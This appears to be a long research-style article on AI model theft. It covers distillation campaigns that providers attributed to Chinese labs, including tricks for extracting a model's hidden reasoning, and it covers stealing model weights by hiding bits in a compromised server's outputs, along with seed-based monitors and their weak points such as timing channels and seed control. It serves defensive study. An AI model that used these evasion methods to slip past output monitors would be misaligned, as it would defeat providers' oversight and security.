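Attacks on a model's final layer don't reveal most of its weights, but a rival company can copy much of what the model does by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this with millions of requests sent through thousands of accounts.

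### What a student model learns from answers

The copier starts with a collection of prompts, such as programming tasks, and has the stronger model (the teacher) answer each one. It then trains a weaker model (the student) to make those answers more probable, by reducing

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y<ₜ)

where x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and q is the probability the student gives each token of that answer.

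Each token of the teacher's output corrects the student slightly. If the teacher returns only the result of a calculation, the student gets a handful of corrections. A worked solution of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000, some at points where the student would have taken a worse step. Over many tasks, the student learns steps that it can also use on new ones. The answers themselves show how to do the task, so the student can learn the skill without having the same base model as the teacher. It usually does need the same base model to pick up a hidden trait from lists of numbers.

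Some campaigns also had Anthropic's model Claude invent tasks or grade answers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A grade may be only a token or two long, but the student model can attempt a task many times and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's example of a distiller's request is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A retailer studying its own sales could send the same prompt, and neither the request nor the answer contains anything forbidden. But the repetition of such prompts across coordinated accounts stood out.

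Some requests in these campaigns really are ordinary. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists methods from a later Anthropic report. Some companies silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, and those requests contain no sign that someone will train on the answers. Some bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, which required no new requests.

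### Capability and protected reasoning

The provider sells a model's skill, and every good answer demonstrates some of it, so the skill is not a secret in the way a PIN is. An observer also has no list of candidate values to narrow down, so the leakage rate in bits has no obvious meaning here. More answers make the student model better, without any single point at which the copier finds the capability.

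LawAI explains that information is a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary outputs. It adds that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning that the provider does not publish.

Providers withhold that reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task. Claude's API returns Claude's reasoning encrypted. Customers can't read it, but they send it back with their next message so that Claude can continue from where it left off.

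Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much access to a model's full reasoning helps someone copy it. 许 reports Anthropic's results for students of Claude Opus 4.8 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's defences. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks, and that students trained on the exact reasoning again did better, even after a little reinforcement learning.

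These scores compare two ways of distilling, so they measure the effect of hiding the reasoning but not how much a student gains from distillation overall. They also don't show whether a student trained on summaries could catch up with more training of its own.

### Anthropic's accusations from February to June

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

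MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Different evidence exposed each campaign:

- **DeepSeek:** The accounts showed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Details attached to the requests led Anthropic to particular researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot AI:** Hundreds of accounts of several types reached Claude by different routes, which made them harder to recognize as one operation. Request details matched the public profiles of senior staff.
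- **MiniMax:** Anthropic used request details and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek sent less than 1% of the exchanges, so a monitor that looked only for heavy use could easily have missed it. Anthropic says that it also compared IP addresses and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

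In February, as The Decoder reported, Google described a single campaign that had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress. In April, the White House alleged in a memo quoted by ASIS International that Chinese campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and techniques to get past safeguards.

Anthropic's next accusation was much larger. In June, it told US senators that some 25,000 fake accounts, which it linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, had exchanged nearly 29 million messages with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In its letter, Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

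The reported figure was higher again by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and according to ClawBeat, it attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation that targeted Claude's reasoning. The June and September figures may cover different periods and accounts, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast the campaign grew. The operators of the various campaigns also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.

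### The US advisory and OpenAI's July campaign

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024 onward. Their requests went through the providers' own interfaces, cloud companies, and services that offer many models and hide the user's identity. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

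The agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription normally supports, new accounts that immediately run at the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, since each may see only part of a campaign.

A third recommendation is to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. This avoids alerting distillers that the provider has noticed them. But a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also say distillers already test the quality of their data to detect such measures.

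The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it required no fraudulent account. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the details less reliable.

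On 30 September, OpenAI gave a more precise account of one campaign. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it observed 4,000 users sending 16,000 prompts that followed a similar pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

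The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out as plain text. The model could read the record, so the users didn't need to break the encryption. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

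Unlike the request for data analysis, these prompts were unusual because they contained reasoning from a different conversation. Once OpenAI understood the trick, its software could block it in each request without first identifying which users were connected. The company also fixed the flaw that allowed the transfer, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring of networks.

### Linking accounts that each do little

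Spreading a campaign over many accounts can leave very little evidence in each:

| Campaign | Accounts or users | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, reported in June | 25,000 | nearly 29 million | about 1,150 |
| OpenAI's July campaign, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

If Alibaba's campaign lasted two months, even its accounts averaged fewer than 20 requests a day, which is light use for a programmer. A per-account request limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many ordinary customers. Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts were used more heavily and must have averaged more than 3,400 requests each.

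Providers therefore look for evidence that supposedly separate accounts have the same operator. Likelihood ratios, which Turing used in codebreaking, show how weak clues can combine. Suppose one pair of accounts in 100,000 has the same operator. Two accounts share a payment card, which is 5,000 times more likely if they have the same operator. They are also active at the same moments (50 times more likely) and send nearly identical prompts (40 times more likely). The card alone raises the odds of a common operator from 1:100,000 to only 1:20, but all three clues together raise them to 100:1.

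These numbers are invented, and the true odds would be lower, because colleagues at an honest company may share a payment card, work the same hours and use the same template. One operator running all the accounts also doesn't prove distillation. A company that builds a product on Claude may send the same instructions with every request, but it has little reason to spread those requests over hundreds of accounts under different names.

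Distillers can remove some of these clues by using separate cards, varying the timing and mixing in other people's traffic. They can also replace banned accounts, and Just Security reports that they did so within hours of Anthropic's bans. This is why OpenAI now bans whole networks of linked accounts when one account exposes the others. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 on OpenAI's November description of its defences, says the bans cover thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

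### Detecting extraction from the distribution of queries

Researchers were looking for signs of extraction in patterns of queries before large language models became common products. In 2018, Mika Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, a detector for extraction attacks on image classifiers. For each new image, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar image that the same client sent earlier and the model put in the same category. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Attackers of the time often made new images by slightly altering earlier ones, so many of the distances were unusually similar. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances deviate too far from a normal distribution. In the researchers' tests, it detected every extraction attack then known, without false alarms.

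However, PRADA examines each client separately. In OpenAI's July campaign, the average user sent four prompts, which provide at most three distances, too few to show how they are distributed. The method also depends on attackers' queries being unnatural, but a company that passes on its own customers' questions sends ordinary queries, which follow an ordinary distribution.

More recently, researchers have studied whether a provider can make the outputs themselves less useful to copiers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test such defences right after the student has trained on the teacher's answers. A real copier would continue with reinforcement learning, and some defences that looked effective before this step failed after it.

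Javaheri and colleagues also found that simple attacks, using data easily obtained from current interfaces, improved a student model's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that any defence that lets a copier approximately reconstruct the reasoning is probably ineffective. They suggest that defences that operate on batches of requests could do better.

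This conflicts with the companies' own tests, in which the full record gave students a clear advantage. The amount of later training may explain some of the difference. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and a student with a weaker start might catch up if it were trained for longer. Nobody has published a comparison of both kinds of student after a full course of training on current models. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, hiding the reasoning mainly makes the copier spend more on computing.

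### Anthropic's defences in October

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The measure is the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before, as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The methods restrict reuse of the encrypted reasoning, use a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalize accounts that keep trying.

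The restrictions target a trick much like the one in OpenAI's July campaign. A distiller could edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its own reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now checks whether each block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to have Claude answer without seeing the block.

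Anthropic introduced this check in stages. It applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because the company saw the most abuse among new accounts. A distiller with an older account can therefore still edit conversations on those four models, though other safeguards remain.

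On several models, a block of reasoning can now be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for distillers to collect conversations with one account and continue them with another after a ban. According to 许, older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones, which prevents a distiller from moving that reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards.

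The classifier looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning within a permitted conversation. 许 says it has blocked requests to translate the earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. The classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

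Legitimate developers bear part of the burden. Many programs summarize the earlier messages of a long conversation to shorten it, or add reminders and change tools during it. Anthropic has built replacements for these functions, but developers may have to change their software to use them. Dropping the blocks avoids errors but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which customers pay for. If the false positive rate applies to each request, a developer who sends 100,000 harmless requests could have up to 100 blocked and still pay for them.

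Anthropic also loses revenue when it blocks distillers, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and called the lost revenue meaningful. Anthropic argues that these incentives make it easier for a provider to do nothing. It urges other providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model.

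The claimed fall of 90% to 99% rests on what Anthropic calls early evidence. A provider can count only the extraction it recognizes, so a campaign that switched to an undetected method would lower the count just as one that stopped would. The remaining volume could also be substantial. If the safeguards had cut the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba by 99%, about 1.5 million would remain, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

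The attacks the classifier has faced so far try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. A distiller can instead give Claude a completed answer and ask it to imagine the reasoning behind it, as Anthropic saw DeepSeek do. Anthropic has classifiers for this too, but these requests are harder to detect because students and auditors also ask for explanations. Purchased transcripts and forwarded customer questions are even harder to stop at the interface. A copier can still train on the visible answers in them when hidden reasoning is restricted.

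### OpenAI's defences and the loss of visibility

OpenAI's interface now works similarly. O'Shei reports that when someone edits an earlier message, the interface automatically drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, because a distiller might have the model put its reasoning there.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance, a single success on GPT-6.2 Astra would still take only about 500 attempts on average. But a distiller needs a new success for each piece of reasoning, so collecting 10,000 pieces would take about five million attempts, compared with about 18,500 on GPT-6 Astra. The extra attempts give the provider more opportunities to notice the accounts.

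The result applies to the attacks that OpenAI tried. 新智元 says the company used six AI models as attackers. Real distillers may find methods that those models did not.

O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also harms the customers who pay for it. An agent's reasoning can be the first sign that it is going wrong, so a customer who can't read it may notice the problem too late to prevent damage. Summaries preserve some of that warning, but they may leave out the step that showed the problem.

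### What the accusations establish

Defenders of the accused companies point out that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and the FBI all call it legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not in itself illegal. The accusations concern false identities, access from places where the developers don't sell their models, and breaches of terms that forbid using outputs to build a competitor. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as a question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

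In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian describes distillation as a widely used way to compress models and the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the affected companies and the US government, which have interests in the outcome. In February, Anthropic presented the campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on advanced chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation. The signals Anthropic published, such as shared payments and a switch of traffic within 24 hours, are good evidence of coordination if its records are accurate. But outsiders can't check those records, and the published evidence is least detailed where it attributes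 a campaign to a particular company.

Claims differ about how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. In February, Anthropic had made the weaker claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances rely to a significant extent on capabilities taken from American models.

The size of the campaigns doesn't show how much the distilled data affected the accused companies' models. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but a small amount of good reasoning data late in training can change a model's abilities considerably. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could do with their own models.

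## Model weights hidden in the outputs of a compromised server

Neither distillation nor the attack on the final layer gives a thief a model's complete weights. But the servers that run the model for customers hold all the weights and constantly send out text.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Roy Rinberg and colleagues, November 2025, revised 2026) considers an intruder who has taken over such a server and hides the weights in its answers. Each answer reads normally, but its choice of words encodes a few bits of the weights. An accomplice outside collects the answers and reassembles the weights from these bits.

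### Weights compared with daily traffic

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a model with 1 TB of weights and a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day. If hidden data filled all of that traffic, the theft would take one day. These sizes are realistic for a popular service. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, for a total of 3 TB a day, and a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 TB.

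The size of the weights helps the defender, because moving terabytes takes a fast connection or a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls that protect its weights, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If traffic rises unusually, security systems can block it. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to become so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

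Such a limit works well on a maintenance connection that rarely needs to send much. A provider can't limit answers as strictly, because customers are paying for them. It can only try to reduce the share of each answer that an intruder controls.

A defender can start by filtering out strange text, such as long strings of digits or text that a second model flags as too improbable. But Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem showing that, if standard cryptography is secure, a sender can hide messages in text that no efficient test can reliably distinguish from honest text. To detect such messages, the defender needs information beyond the text itself about how the server chose the words.

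### Checking an answer against its seed

The random choices in a model's answer come from a seed, a number that software expands into a long series of random-looking numbers. With the same model, context and seed, the software should choose the same tokens again. The defence uses this in four steps:

1. A trusted system logs every input and output, the seed, and the version of the model and code.
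2. A separate verification server picks a random share of the logged answers and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. It scores each token by how plausibly the recorded seed produced it.
4. The security team investigates when too many tokens are implausible.

The verification server feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. If one token differs from the one the seed should produce, the server can still check the rest, because it computes each later position from the text that was actually sent. The single pass is also about 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer again.

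Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every logit and picking the highest total, a method known as the Gumbel-max trick. Suppose three tokens are in the running:

| Token | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| a | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| this | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

With this seed, the correct token is "the", which wins by 0.02. If small calculation errors shift the logits by a few hundredths, an honest server might write "a" instead, but not "this". A token's score estimates its probability of winning, given errors of the usual size. The verification server accepts every token whose score is above a threshold, which here would be "the" and "a".

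Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *DiFR* to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. After 300 tokens, their score could distinguish a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A provider could defeat a simpler test, which measured only how probable the text was on average, by adjusting the model's randomness until the average matched. The test that used the seed still worked after this adjustment.

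The check can also detect ordinary faults, which gives providers a reason to run it even if they don't expect a theft. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### Why honest runs still differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

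A language model adds up enormous numbers of terms in an order that depends on the processor type, the software and how many requests the server batches together. Batch size changes with demand, so even an unchanged server can compute slightly different logits for the same input a minute later. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, a tiny difference can also change which components the model uses.

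These errors rarely change the result. Karvonen and colleagues compared honest runs of three models across different processors and software. About 99% of tokens matched exactly for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and between 95% and nearly 100% did for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

Most of this agreement does not depend on the seed, because at most positions one token is far more probable than the others. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched. The correct seed determines the token at most of the remaining positions. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that honest errors could still change the token at about 2% of positions.

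Removing all the errors would close these positions to an intruder. According to Karvonen and colleagues, special software can produce identical results on fixed hardware, but real services often combine several types of processor and software. The provider would still have to log and recompute answers, because an intruder would not be running the provider's unmodified software.

### How many bits an accepted token can carry

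If the verification server accepts a set A of tokens at some position, the intruder can choose among |A| possibilities there. The choice can carry at most log₂|A| bits. With one accepted token it carries nothing, with two it carries one bit, and with eight it carries three. For a whole answer, the limit is

hidden bits ≤ Σₜ log₂|Aₜ|

where Aₜ is the accepted set at position t. This holds for every method of hiding data, including ones nobody has invented yet, provided that the intruder sends only accepted tokens.

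If a share p of positions is open, with q accepted tokens at each, a sender can send at most p · log₂q bits per token on average. With 2% of positions open and two choices at each, the limit is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits per token, or about ten bits in an answer of 500 tokens. A sender who could use any token from a vocabulary of 150,000 could send about 17 bits per token.

However, because each choice changes the text that follows, an intruder might be able to explore many continuations and send one with unusually many open positions. Rinberg and colleagues prove that this barely helps if the intruder can explore only a limited number of continuations, the random numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, and the accomplice doesn't know the seed. The limit is then (p + δ) · log₂q for any small margin δ, except with a probability that shrinks rapidly as answers get longer. A provider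 could restrict the search by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed.

The paper also gives a formula for what it calls a stronger bound. With the same 2% and two choices, this formula gives 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the limit just derived, so the printed formula probably contains an error.

### Tests on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They then counted the tokens that the verification server would accept at each position and calculated the most data any intruder could hide, without building an attack.

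The score alone worked imperfectly. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test based on each token's rank among the raw logits:

| Class | Score | Rank among raw logits | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | above the threshold | any | log₂ of the number of accepted tokens |
| Suspicious | below the threshold | top 8 | 3 bits |
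| Dangerous | below the threshold | lower than 8 | about 17 bits |

With this classification, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity on the Qwen model, or about 0.09 bits per token. That is more than the idealized 0.02 bits, but it would still slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example with 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of daily traffic, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The method worked slightly less well with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

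The false positive rate at this setting is unclear. The abstract gives a rate below 1%, the introduction gives 0.01%, and the discussion calls it only "minimal". The results section shows how the rate trades off against leakage but gives no single figure. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.01% would mean at least one flagged token in about 2.5% of honest 250-token answers, while a rate of 1% would mean at least one in about 92% of such answers.

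The 200-fold slowdown also depends on an unrealistic comparison with an intruder who uses all 17 bits per token. That intruder would send gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, tokens generated by the same Qwen model without tampering have only about 0.4 bits of unpredictability each. An intruder who kept the text statistically normal could hide roughly that much per token at most, and at that rate the theft would take about 44 days. Checking the seed would slow this theft by a factor of about five, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies used different prompts.

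### What sets the length of a theft

Slowing the leak gives the defender little time if the service is large enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a cluster of 200,000 processors that each write 2,000 tokens a second. If verification still lets through about 0.1 bits per token, the cluster could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days.

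That cluster would generate about 35 trillion tokens a day, more than a hundred times the text in Rinberg and colleagues' example. The calculation also assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the intruder controls every output.

Both calculations assume that the accomplice can read every answer, but an accomplice would normally see only the answers sent to their own accounts. Brown and colleagues suppose that an attacker could run 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the users in their scenario, without attracting attention. If those accounts received 0.2% of the traffic, the theft would take 500 times as long.

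In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) measured a slowdown of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker also controlled the prompts.

### Telling a slow leak from honest errors

An intruder who stays within the accepted tokens looks normal at every position, but the intruder's departures from the seed may still be detectable when answers are combined. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested this in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Across four models, honest servers departed from the seed in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one departure, so a single departure is weak evidence of an intruder.

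Rinberg and colleagues first tried an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token in a series of 250 answers. It went off in at least 98% of honest series. It never went off for a simulated intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder used only likely tokens, which count as "suspicious" at worst. This intruder hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, above the limit of about 0.09. The limit therefore holds only if the provider also acts when suspicious tokens become too common. The researchers leave that policy to the provider, including which outputs to pool.

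Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own method considers where each departure happens. It measures the gap between the two highest totals at that position. In the earlier example the gap is only 0.02, so honest errors could easily change the token. If "the" had led by 2 instead, honest errors would almost never change it, and a departure there would be much more suspicious. The researchers chose seven minimum gaps and used honest answers to estimate how often an answer contains a departure at a gap of at least each size. The monitor then keeps a running score for each minimum gap. Every score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

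E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a departure at a gap of at least that size and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with such a departure multiplies the score by 5.5, and one without it halves the score. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If departures become more common, the monitor can choose λ so that the score tends to rise.

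The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, allowing for errors in estimating q. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and server software stay similar to those used to estimate q.

The method detected the intruder without the seed in every series, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could depart from it only where the two highest totals were nearly tied, and was much harder to catch. The researchers tried three leakage rates on each model:

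| Model | Lowest rate: bits per token, series detected | Middle rate: bits per token, series detected | Highest rate: bits per token, series detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007, 0% | 0.018, 46% | 0.036, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010, 6% | 0.026, 100% | 0.047, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010, 0% | 0.024, 0% | 0.046, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007, 0% | 0.017, 0% | 0.030, 0% |

Detection was worst on the last two models, both mixtures of experts, whose honest runs more often depart from the seed at wide gaps. The 1,000 series for each model were drawn at random from the same recorded answers, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would. Each series ended after 250 answers, and some undetected leaks might have become visible in a longer series.

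An intruder who can hide 0.03 bits per token without being detected would need almost a trillion 280-token answers to send out 1 TB of weights, but only about 15 to send out a 128-bit encryption key from the same server.

### What the defence takes for granted

The limit on hidden bits depends on several trusted components, including the log. If the intruder could log an honest answer and send a different one, every check would pass. The logging system therefore has to record what actually leaves the data centre, and any later change to the record should be detectable. Each answer must also match a request, so that the server can't send unrequested messages.

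The provider can check a small share of answers if it keeps the selection secret. An intruder who knew which answers would be checked could hide the data in the others. When 1% of answers contain forbidden tokens, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one such answer, however many answers the service sends. But checking more answers does not reveal an intruder who uses only tokens that the check accepts.

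The intruder must not control the seed either. An intruder who could generate 1,000 answers to the same prompt, each with a different seed, and choose which one to send would convey about 10 bits through the choice. Every token would pass verification, because the recorded seed did produce it. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of seeds and a limit on retries.

The verification server also holds the weights, so the provider has to protect it separately. It should be easier to protect than the main servers, because it only needs to send out its verdicts and doesn't have to be fast. The provider could cut it off from most networks and cap its outgoing data far more tightly.

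The assumption that there are no timing channels may be the hardest to satisfy. A compromised server controls when it sends each piece of an answer, and the check covers only the words. If delays conveyed even 0.1 bits per token, they would carry five times as much as the 2% of positions that are open. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending answers at a steady pace and padding their lengths, similar to providers' defenses against eavesdroppers on encrypted chats. In that case, padding and grouping only partly hid the signal, even though it was unintentional.

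The tests also leave out speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up their models. Rinberg's and Karvonen's groups both explain how to extend the check to it, but neither tested the extension.

### Compressing the weights before the theft

An intruder can shorten the theft by compressing the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later with more training.

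Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random starting weights scored 25.6% after the same training, so the compressed weights had preserved most of the original model's knowledge. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

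The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The researchers also closely approximated Llama 3 70B's weights with 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not test whether the compressed model still worked, so the result does not show that a thief could shrink a large model 160-fold and still use it.

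Compressing the weights 14-fold would shorten a 200-day theft to about two weeks. Compression saves less time if the provider already stores the weights in a compact form. If the weights start at 8 bits per parameter, compressing them to the same final size is a 7-fold reduction, which would shorten a 200-day theft to about a month.

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long it would take to steal the 3.6 TB model through 200,000 accounts if hidden data made up a tenth of the output. Their assumptions give these times:

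| Daily output per user | Original weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. An intruder using text alone would then have a 0.25% chance of extracting the original weights undetected, and an 83% chance if the weights were compressed 32-fold. But they didn't test compression that high on the exam, and at 28-fold, Qwen2-1.5B's score had already fallen to 48.4%.

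If checking the seeds limited hidden data to 0.09 bits per token, sending the compressed weights through text would take about 20 years instead of the 188 days in the text row. But Rinberg and colleagues' check applies to the tokens a language model writes, so it would not cover data hidden in images, sound or video. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's weights on separate servers from the systems that produce the final media, and strictly limiting the data that passes between them.

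They also tested three ways of changing the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress increased its compressed size by only 3% to 10%. Regularly rewriting the weights in an equivalent form was meant to stop pieces stolen at different times from fitting together, but the researchers found a way to undo much of the rewriting. The most promising method was a watermark, which embeds 128 bits in the weights to record where and when the provider installed that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training, though the researchers didn't try to remove it deliberately. If a stolen model turns up elsewhere, the watermark can help investigators trace which server it came from, but it doesn't slow the theft.

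## What aggregate monitoring detects that inspection of single outputs misses

In each of the eight cases, judging outputs one at a time missed at least part of the leak:

| Secret | Size | Leakage rate | Who combines the outputs | What single checks missed | What detected or stopped the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN in the context | 13.3 bits | At least 0.27 bits per list | Anyone with the lists and a copy of the model | Traces in lists without the PIN or a near copy | Keeping the PIN out of the context |
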